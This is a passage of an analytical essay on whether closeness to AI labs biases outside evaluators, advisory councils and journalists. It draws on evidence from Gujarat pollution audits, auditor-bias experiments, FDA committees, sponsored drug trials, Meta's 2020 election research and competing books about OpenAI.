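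The column on staff shows the opposite trend, at least at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. The rule protects OpenAI from having one engineer's complaint published as a finding. It also lets the company keep what its staff say from the public when Apollo has no other proof, and the facts a company least wants to confirm are usually known to only a few employees.

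### One finding under different terms

METR's work at Anthropic shows what these clauses do. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR read a private version that was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, so "roughly two" would have been more informative.

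METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. That is awkward for Anthropic, since the threshold is meant to give everyone timely warning.

Under the contracts that OpenAI published in 2025, the evaluator would have needed the lab's approval to publish this finding. The finding came from non-public documents and unreleased models, so the lab could have blocked nearly all of it. The contract terms were also confidential, so the evaluator could not have explained its silence.

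Under Amodei's September pledge, the public would have read the finding, and Anthropic could have removed evidence only in the categories he allowed, such as commercially sensitive material. Training data and scores for unreleased models would be commercially sensitive by almost any definition. So even under the pledge, readers would probably have seen the conclusion without most of the evidence.

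The signed terms were looser than the pledge, since Anthropic could redact anything non-public without fitting it into one of the pledge's categories. In practice, the reason Anthropic gave would have met the pledged standard anyway. On 5 November, more than three months after the date in question, the public read that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, that METR's best guess was a doubling of speed, and that most of the best evidence was missing.

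If an evaluator with Apollo's terms had made the same finding at OpenAI, it would still have published the conclusion, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The interviews would have been harder to use. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. An evaluator can hardly prove opinions like these from documents. If OpenAI declined to attest to them, the public would learn that it had declined and how this limited the conclusions, but not what the researchers had said.

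Under Transluce's terms, the public might have read nothing about the models that mattered most, because the evidence concerned models the company was using internally and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about those. Transluce is allowed to say that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, but it is not clear how much it could say about a finding that rests entirely on an unreleased model. The Safety and Security Committee would get the full findings. If OpenAI later released the model, Transluce could presumably test the public version and publish those results, but OpenAI's staff would have been working with the model for months by then.

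## Whether closeness changes what people conclude

METR has criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports and kept its access to the company, but a few such cases aren't enough to establish how often or how much closeness biases judgement. Other industries have better data, because for decades their companies have paid auditors, doctors and scientists to assess their products.

When an expert with ties to a company reaches a conclusion that suits it, the company may have chosen someone who already agreed, it may have steered the expert towards questions with convenient answers, or the tie may have changed the expert's judgement. These effects can produce identical reports but need different remedies. For example, if a lab picks evaluators who already agree with it, guaranteeing their pay won't help much.

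### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that an auditor's terms affect what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to choose and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

Everyone involved thought the audit system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The system already had safeguards like those people now propose for AI. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

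Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

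Late in the second year the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. Their estimates imply roughly these results:

| Pollution readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
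| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old rules tended to invent readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

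Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. So the reform changed how firms reported, rather than just attracting more honest auditors.

The plants under the new rules also responded, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

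Even so, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, many of which stayed over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was just over.

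Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a period longer than two years.

The 29% figure is weak evidence about AI evaluators, who spend weeks on their work and in some cases take no fee. The finding about audit firms that worked under both sets of rules should apply better to them, because it shows how much the same people's reports can depend on who appoints and pays them. From 2028, Illinois law lets AI developers hire their own auditors, which is closer to the old Gujarat system than to the new one.

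Copying the reform for AI would be hard for two reasons. First, Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, while frontier AI has only a few qualified evaluators. Second, METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement, which an engineer can take again ten days later. Two careful teams could read the evidence behind that estimate differently without either being biased.

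### Bias without dishonesty

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false. AI evaluators are more likely to be sincere, but their judgement might still shift without their noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that this is how most financial auditors go wrong, and called the process "moral seduction".

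In their account, an auditor's judgment slips one step at a time. The auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was too lenient, so the auditor lets that pass as well. By the fourth year, auditor and client are hiding the problem together. An evaluator who reviews a series of a lab's safety reports could drift in the same way. METR publishes its original reviews beside its updated ones, which would make such drift easier to spot.

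If bias works like this, looking for proof of corruption is the wrong test. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditing in 2000, its commissioners wanted an email or memo showing deliberate bias, which an auditor unaware of the bias would not write. The industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and his co-authors compared demanding this kind of proof to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular person's lung cancer.

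That argument has a weakness, because it would let critics suspect any auditor without evidence. The 2006 article draws on earlier research and acknowledges that some of it conflicts. For example, studies disagreed about whether consulting fees bias auditors, and there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to dismiss auditors makes audits worse. Another scholar, Nelson, argued for collecting more data before reforming the profession. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier.

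Three experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five made-up cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Nobody's real pay or job depended on the answers. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

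That gap is modest and would have been easy to miss in a smaller sample. But the auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The researchers also tested a simple remedy. People tend to accept someone else's biased figure more readily than they would propose it themselves, so half the auditors worked out their own answer before seeing the company's. This made no significant difference. METR made a similar change when it moved from reviewing Anthropic's risk reports to making its own estimate of the company's research speed. The change has other advantages, but the experiment gives little reason to think it removes bias.

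The other two experiments each used 112 members of the public, in groups of four made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients on the price, the agents privately estimated the company's value and earned extra money if their estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. In the first of these two, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

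The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but not by how much. Sellers' agents thought they had overestimated by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought they had underestimated by about $0.1 million. Together, these amounts explain only about an eighth of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Agents' private estimates leaned towards their clients by similar amounts whether they received a flat fee, a payment that rose as their client got a better price, or the prospect of more work from the client. In the last experiment every agent got the same flat fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their client while others never met theirs. The agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been chance. With only about nine agents in each combination of role and conditions, neither experiment could have detected a moderate effect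 of money or acquaintance.

In these results, the agents were swayed most by whose side they were on. That fits the Gujarat experiment, in which the reform changed who the auditors worked for as well as how much they earned. An evaluator who takes no money from a lab but thinks of the work as helping it may still favor the lab.

The agents in the experiments with buyers and sellers, however, had to argue for their clients before trying to be neutral, while METR and Apollo don't have to argue for anyone. The agents' situation is closer to that of Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, or of a council member whom a company has asked to help improve a product.

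The 2006 article recommends making auditors answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinions they can't easily guess. This would also protect AI evaluators from bias towards their colleagues' views. Evaluators know that many of their colleagues worry a great deal about catastrophic risks from AI. If people lean towards the known views of those they answer to, some evaluators may exaggerate a danger to please their colleagues, and others may play it down to please a lab.

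### Advisors chosen for their views

The closest parallel to a lab's advisory council is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system of more than 30 committees of outside experts, which advise it on drugs and other scientific questions. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members of its drug committees cast between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial interest in only the company whose product was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members who had served on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds.

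If members without ties voted for a product half the time, those odds would mean that 60% of members with an interest in only that company would vote for it, as would 83% of its current or former board advisors. But a company has good reason to invite experts who already admire its products onto its boards, so the votes can't show whether serving on a board changed anyone's mind.

At the FDA, members with interests in both the company and its competitors were no more likely to favour the company than members without ties. This is an argument against the labs' idea of barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. The ban would leave evaluators who have ties to several companies with a tie to only one, which is the kind associated with biased votes.

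The FDA evidence is less settled than that one study suggests. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results on whether financial ties were associated with members' votes. The association was much stronger for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. About a quarter of these speakers disclosed financial ties, and those who did had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Selection probably explains much of this, since people who already want a drug approved have more reason to come and speak.

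Some ties don't show up in an advisor's own finances. The FDA's committees include patients' and consumers' representatives, who seldom personally take money from drug companies. But *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68% of patient advocacy organisations accept industry donations, and that 12% get more than half their funding from industry. An AI lab that checked only its civil-society advisors' personal finances could miss a grant to their employer.

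### Questions that suit the sponsor

Research on drug trials shows how much a company can gain by deciding what to test. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers on whether industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices favour the sponsor. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

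Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reported that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

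The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the bias. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), they thought sponsors could influence a study through its research questions, its design, its analysis, its choice of which results to report, and "spin" in its conclusions.

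A company can test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's, and the result would mislead doctors even if every step of the trial were honest. Part of the difference between company-funded and other trials may also be innocent, since companies have reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. The ratio was 0.83, so if 90 in every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that fitted their data, about 75 in every 100 sponsored ones would. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Independent experiments found larger benefits than sponsored ones, but 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 independent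 ones. The difference in conclusions is small enough to be chance.

Sharing the cost with other funders may slightly reduce a sponsor's influence on results. Among the most-cited industry-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Mixed funding may not have caused the difference, since other funders may have chosen trials that were less likely to succeed.

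AI labs control what outsiders can test at least as much as drug companies do, because nobody else has their unreleased models. An evaluator that is free to publish anything can still give a misleading picture if the lab chose which models and records to share. Apollo's plan to report the questions it couldn't assess is a good protection against this, and drug trials rarely include anything similar.

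Spin will be harder to detect in AI evaluations than in medicine. Researchers found it in drug studies by comparing each paper's conclusions with its data. Outsiders could not fully do this for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Meta and the 2020 election

Technology companies have rarely let outsiders study them in a way that would show all three effects, but Meta came close in 2020, when it worked with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Joshua Tucker, who led them with Talia Stroud, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence".

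The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner had attended about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people on the project and read its internal documents. His job was to judge whether Meta had got the academics to pursue questions that suited the company.

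The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In some of the experiments, researchers showed users posts chronologically instead of in the algorithm's order, or removed reshared posts. Three of the four studies found that such changes did not significantly reduce political polarisation over about three months, according to Just Security.

Wagner, in a commentary in *Science*, called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it should not be a model for later projects because the academics had "independence by permission". His evidence supports that verdict, since the academics were free to reach their own conclusions but Meta had a lot of influence over what they could ask.

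Strong arrangements protected the conclusions. The academics had the final say on research design and interpretation, and registered their plans before the experiments began. Meta's executives were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. When Meta wanted to release its own statement on the findings before the papers came out, Tucker and Stroud objected, and the company waited.

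Meta controlled the questions in subtler ways. It let the academics vary existing features but not invent new ones to test. Only employees could work with raw data on individual users, and the academics had refused to become employees. Meta's researchers had expected the platform experiments to show the smallest effects, and they suggested finishing those first. Wagner said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that this could look like a plan to make the first headlines reassuring. But experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, so the academics had their own good reasons to agree.

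Meta's staff may also have answered questions truthfully without volunteering anything. Former employees told Wagner to expect this. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was using. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. An evaluator at an AI lab could run into the same problem, especially at OpenAI after the dismissals of October 2026.

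Meta chose the academics from a group that already had links to the company, and Wagner accepted that critics could call them "pre-vetted". But some of them had criticised Meta for years, so it had not chosen only supporters.

The participants mostly defended the research. Columbia Journalism Review reported that several of them, and Wagner, said Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the work. Times Higher Education reported that people involved thought the data very valuable but warned against copying the arrangement. These positions are compatible, because a company can supply nearly everything researchers ask for and still affect the results if the researchers don't know what else to ask for.

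Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that the platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner answered that nobody serious had claimed they did, and that an election campaign was the least likely time to see polarisation fall. *Science* and some of the academics also disagreed with Clegg's reading. Meta may therefore have influenced public opinion more through its own account of the papers than through the papers themselves, and no agreement about editorial control would have prevented that.

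A later dispute concerned emergency measures that Meta took on its platforms around the 2020 election, which the academics might not have been able to see. Tech Policy Press complained that the public still knows little about these measures and noted that Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election. If the measures had already changed the ordinary feed, the experiments compared their altered feeds with an unusual version of Facebook. An evaluator at an AI lab would make the equivalent mistake by testing a model without knowing that the lab had temporary safeguards in place.

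### Measuring the effect at AI labs

None of these studies concerned advisors to frontier AI labs. On AI research more broadly, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Such a comparison can show that two industries use similar methods, but testing whether the money changed academics' conclusions would take something more like the Gujarat back-checks.

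A study of advisory councils would need a record of how each member voted or what each one advised. Researchers could study the FDA's committees because they had data on members' votes and financial interests. Members must declare those interests on a form that the FDA reviews, although GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that the agency should be more open about how it decides what counts as a conflict. AI labs don't publish their advisors' votes or financial interests. OpenAI's well-being council unanimously opposed adult mode, but the public knows this only because someone told a newspaper.

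The effect of closeness on evaluators is hard to measure because there are few evaluations. Suppose half of all evaluations by people without ties to a lab reached a favourable conclusion, and closeness raised that share by as much as sponsorship did in Cochrane's review, to 67%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 130 evaluations of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the effect were as large as the one in Gujarat, they would need about 40 of each kind. OpenAI has named four embedded assessors, so collecting even 40 evaluations by embedded assessors would take years.

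Labs could allow back-checks much sooner. Someone outside the lab could choose a second team at random. That team would rework a fifth of an evaluator's findings from the same unredacted evidence, under the same duty of secrecy, and the evaluator would not know which findings would be checked. There would be too few results at first to estimate bias reliably, but the prospect of a check might improve evaluators' work straight away. In Gujarat, auditors whose work had recently been back-checked seemed to become more accurate, even at plants under the old rules.

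Researchers could also repeat the 139-auditor experiment with AI evaluators. Judging by the number of people who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, there are probably enough of them. Each participant would judge the same evidence about an invented model, after reading that either a lab or a regulator had hired them. This would be cheap and wouldn't need any lab's permission. But it would measure only the effect of imagining a role for an hour or so, whereas METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

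## Journalists and access to AI companies

Journalists are easier to study than advisors or evaluators because they publish nearly everything they conclude. Sometimes two journalists cover the same company at the same time, one with its help and one without. In May 2025, for example, Keach Hagey and Karen Hao published books about OpenAI on the same day. Sam Altman had agreed to talk to Hagey, but OpenAI had shut Hao out.

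### What companies offer reporters

A company can offer a reporter interviews, an early version of a product, an office tour, or news under embargo, which the reporter receives early and agrees not to publish until a set time. It can stop offering these whenever it likes. A reporter who loses embargoed briefings will publish after rivals, and one who loses interviews will have fewer quotes from the people making the decisions. Wanting to keep this access can influence a reporter even without a contract.

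Some invitations limit what journalists can report. OccupySF's *I went inside OpenAI’s secretive San Francisco headquarters* describes how a tech journalist scanned a code to get past the guard at OpenAI's unmarked offices and attend an "off-the-record educational seminar". The journalist wrote about the visit but could not report what the company said at the seminar.

Hao thinks this kind of dependence is very common in AI coverage. She blamed it on journalism's weak finances in Cadwalladr's *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026), because many publications need scoops that companies can supply to attract readers and sell subscriptions.

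In *Persona Non Grata?* (2016), the management researchers Shani and Westphal found that chief executives distance themselves even from journalists who have criticised other companies' leaders, and that journalists treated this way wrote less negatively afterwards. The study wasn't an experiment, so something else may explain part of the change. AI labs may also behave differently, since they compete fiercely and one lab may be glad to talk to a reporter whom another has shut out.

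### Karen Hao and OpenAI

Hao was early in her career at MIT Technology Review when her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit. She spent three days at OpenAI in 2019. It presented itself as open but, she told Cadwalladr, tightly controlled what she saw and whom she could talk to. When she asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever why they should spend billions of dollars on this problem and not another, she remembers Brockman pausing for about 12 seconds.

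Hao's profile came out in February 2020 and argued that OpenAI's public image did not match its conduct. The company's behaviour towards her was part of the evidence, so she could hardly have made the argument as well without the visit. Hao thinks she was "quite nice to them". Others disagreed at the time, including the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, who had criticised OpenAI before and thought the profile read like a hit piece without an actual hit.

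OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years, she told Democracy Now! She later learned that Altman had told staff in an email that the article was bad and would affect fundraising. By her account, he advised against a public fight because it would bring her more attention. She says that when she was writing her book, OpenAI promised for months to cooperate but never did.

The claim that OpenAI blacklisted Hao rests mostly on her own account, but what OpenAI did later is consistent with it. Shortly before her book came out, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books about it, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. He added that some people were "so intent on twisting things". Hao told Big Think that the company had not otherwise responded to her book.

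Being shut out does not seem to have softened Hao's work. *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, correspondence and documents. Hao said that her mentors had told her there would always be another way in, and that she learned early to report without the company's help. But people know her story because she succeeded, and they are less likely to hear from a reporter who lost access and moved to an easier subject.

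Hao corrected two claims in the book, both about water. The first was that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's residents. Hao (2025) explained that she had relied on a government document that gave the residents' use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. With the right units, the data centre could use about 5.33 billion litres a year and the roughly 88,000 residents used about 5.10 billion, a ratio of about 1.05. The second claim was that AI could "consume" over a trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. She changed "consume" to "use", because much of the water returns to its source, and added that the water was predominantly fresh, not all fresh.

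Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, found the Chilean error, according to Undark (2025). In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley put the true ratio at about 0.22, which would make the original figure about 4,500 times too high. He and Hao still disagree because she uses the maximum Google would be allowed to draw, while he estimates what the site would actually use. Hao's choice is defensible for a sentence about what a site "could" use, but most readers would probably read the figure as a forecast.

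Neither correction concerns OpenAI, so they don't weaken Hao's reporting on the company much. They do show a disadvantage of writing against a company rather than with it. A company that has agreed to check facts has a strong incentive to catch a thousandfold error that favours its critics. Hao had no such check on this figure, or it didn't work. But the error came to light because an unfriendly reader could examine her sources, some of which she sent him herself. No reader could check METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

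### The same story with and without cooperation

Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, based *The Optimist* on more than 200 interviews, according to its publisher, W. W. Norton. Several were with Altman, and they produced personal material that Hao could not get directly, such as his memory of believing as a child that computers would someday learn to think. The interviews were less useful on harder questions, and Altman mostly equivocated when Hagey asked him about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, according to Publishers Weekly.

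The most damaging parts of Hagey's book came from other people. She reported that senior managers at Altman's first company, Loopt, had complained to its board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. She also reported that his dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 began with complaints from Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, rather than with the outside directors.

Transformer's *Book Review* compared the two books and found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's, and often expanded on it. Both concluded that Altman had misled his directors. The reviewer thought Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially about the agreements OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign, while Hao was unsparing.

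This comparison is small, but its result resembles the spin that Cochrane's reviewers found in the conclusions of sponsored drug studies. Access seems to have made Hagey interpret some facts more generously, and to have made little difference to which facts she found. Her more generous interpretation may not be due to access, since she could simply have found Altman's explanations more persuasive than Hao did.

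The reviewer nevertheless thought Hagey's book was better. Hao's reporting was "exemplary", but her polemics often undermined it. She dismissed catastrophic risks as speculation and compared the AI boom to slavery and colonialism. So Hao had a slant too, even though she had no access to protect. Other reviewers didn't find Hagey soft. Book Marks' *The Optimist* quotes Tim Wu in the New York Times calling it "No hagiography".

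### Thirty hours with Demis Hassabis

Sebastian Mallaby had closer access to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, than Hagey seems to have had to Altman. Mallaby, a journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent nearly four years on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his book about Hassabis. At a launch event transcribed in the Council's *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he said he had stopped counting after 30 hours with Hassabis. He also spoke to about a hundred other people, including some who had worked with Altman, but not to Altman himself.

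That let him describe scenes an outsider would struggle to reconstruct. He saw Hassabis just after ChatGPT went viral and heard him say, "this is war." He could also explain a decision behind DeepMind's protein-folding system, which later won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. When the system was already the best in the world, the project's leader wanted to declare victory. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings, saw how freely ideas were flowing, and judged that they had more to try. He replaced the leader and continued the project.

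Mallaby also used his independence to devote a chapter to Hassabis's long attempt to separate DeepMind from Google, and Hassabis "didn't like it". The Wire praised him for returning repeatedly to safety and to the failure of every experiment in governing AI, including DeepMind's panel of health reviewers.

Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) identified other gaps. It said insider accounts this rich are rare, but that the book gives little sense of how DeepMind's discoveries made their way into Google's services. It also said the book leaves out public funding. In 2009, when no one else would fund ImageNet, America's National Science Foundation gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars for it. That image collection was behind a breakthrough in 2012. One would expect these omissions from a book built around one scientist's memories, because he was not present for the events it leaves out.

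Mallaby may also have come to like Hassabis too much. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* observed that Mallaby contrasts Hassabis with Altman and Elon Musk by stressing the cosy London pub where he and Hassabis met. Mallaby told the launch audience that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety. To show that he hadn't been taken in, he described a friend who had lectured Hassabis at a children's party on how to build AI. Hassabis had politely called it a very good idea. The story is decent evidence that Hassabis is polite, but it has almost no bearing on what he would do if a safety test threatened a product launch.

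Mallaby was more critical of Altman, whom he never interviewed. He remarked that Altman "does not have a degree, let alone a Nobel Prize", and has argued that OpenAI, unlike AI in general, is a financial bubble. He may be right about the bubble, since Google can pay for its research out of profits and OpenAI can't. But it is hard to be equally fair to two competitors after spending 30 hours with one and none with the other.

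The New Yorker's 2026 profile of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, relied much more on people who had fallen out with him. The Chip Letter thought it contained no single piece of conclusive evidence but a steady accumulation of bad behaviour. The profile still included Altman's reply that he didn't recall the remark about his personality. A reporter can get a company's side without depending on its goodwill for the story.

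### Stories that nobody at the company offered

Much of what the public knows about outside advisors came from reporting the labs hadn't arranged. Somebody told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's well-being council had unanimously opposed adult mode. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Former staff and documents revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. The companies had reasons to keep these matters private, so a reporter who relied on scheduled interviews would probably have missed them.

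The litigation between Musk and Altman also helped, by releasing emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed hiring Sutskever away from Google. Although Mallaby had no access to Altman, he used the emails to describe how the founders saw themselves as the virtuous alternative.

Leaks have their own bias, because sources choose what to pass on and often have a grievance or want to help a rival. An anonymous source may also know only part of the story. The best reporting on OpenAI's board used former insiders' accounts of what happened and included the company's reply.

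### Licensing deals and the purchase of TBPN

Publishers have financial interests in AI companies, regardless of their reporters' views. The Associated Press has licensed part of its archive to OpenAI since 2023. In 2024 OpenAI signed deals with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, with Vox Media, and with Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker and Wired. The Journal reported that its parent's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, so its financial interest is opposed to OpenAI's.

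The deals have not stopped critical stories. The Journal broke the news about the well-being council, the New Yorker published the profile of Altman, and Vox reported on the exit agreements in the same month that its parent announced its deal. Hagey finished a critical biography of Altman while OpenAI was paying her employer's owner. Newsrooms usually keep their reporters out of business negotiations, and that separation seems to have held. These examples don't show whether any editor passed over a story, or cut a paragraph from one, because of the money.

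Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't always reach readers. Vox adds a note about its deal with OpenAI to its articles on the company, but someone who reads another outlet's summary of a Vox story probably won't see the note.

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, put the price in the "low hundreds of millions". OpenAI (2026) said that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protects this. In Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman said he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". OpenAI has also funded some of Axios' local newsrooms.

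The rest of the announcement makes TBPN's editorial independence hard to believe. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political and policy work, and OpenAI wants the team's help with marketing outside the show. The same people will discuss OpenAI on air and promote it off air, which is uncomfortably like Arthur Andersen auditing Enron while selling it consulting. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who would enforce the editorial clause or whether the hosts could lose their jobs over a broadcast. By contrast, a trust protects members of Meta's Oversight Board from dismissal.

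The public may not have lost much when OpenAI bought TBPN. PPC Land argued that the show was "built on access and affability" and was not a news organisation. If so, its independence was already limited, and the purchase mainly formalised an existing dependence.

### Whose announcements become news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, is the best-known attempt to measure how closely AI coverage follows the companies' lead. It covers 760 articles that six British news outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

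These figures are from before ChatGPT, and coverage of lawsuits, job losses and data centres has probably changed the mix since then. They also measure attention rather than approval, since an article prompted by a product launch can be scathing. But they do suggest that companies had a lot of influence over which subjects reporters wrote about. Drug companies get the same advantage from choosing which trials to run. A reporter can cover every launch fairly and still never write about a subject that no company announces.

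### Habits that advisors could borrow

Reporters covering contentious stories try not to rely on sources the company picked. Hagey and Hao could check Altman's account against those of hundreds of other people. OpenAI's rules on talking to its staff prevent Apollo's evaluators from doing this freely inside the company. But advisors could talk to former staff, and to outside experts who disagree with the lab, before accepting its description of a problem. A member of a well-being council, for example, doesn't need permission to ask a suicide researcher what the company's briefing left out, as long as the question reveals nothing confidential.

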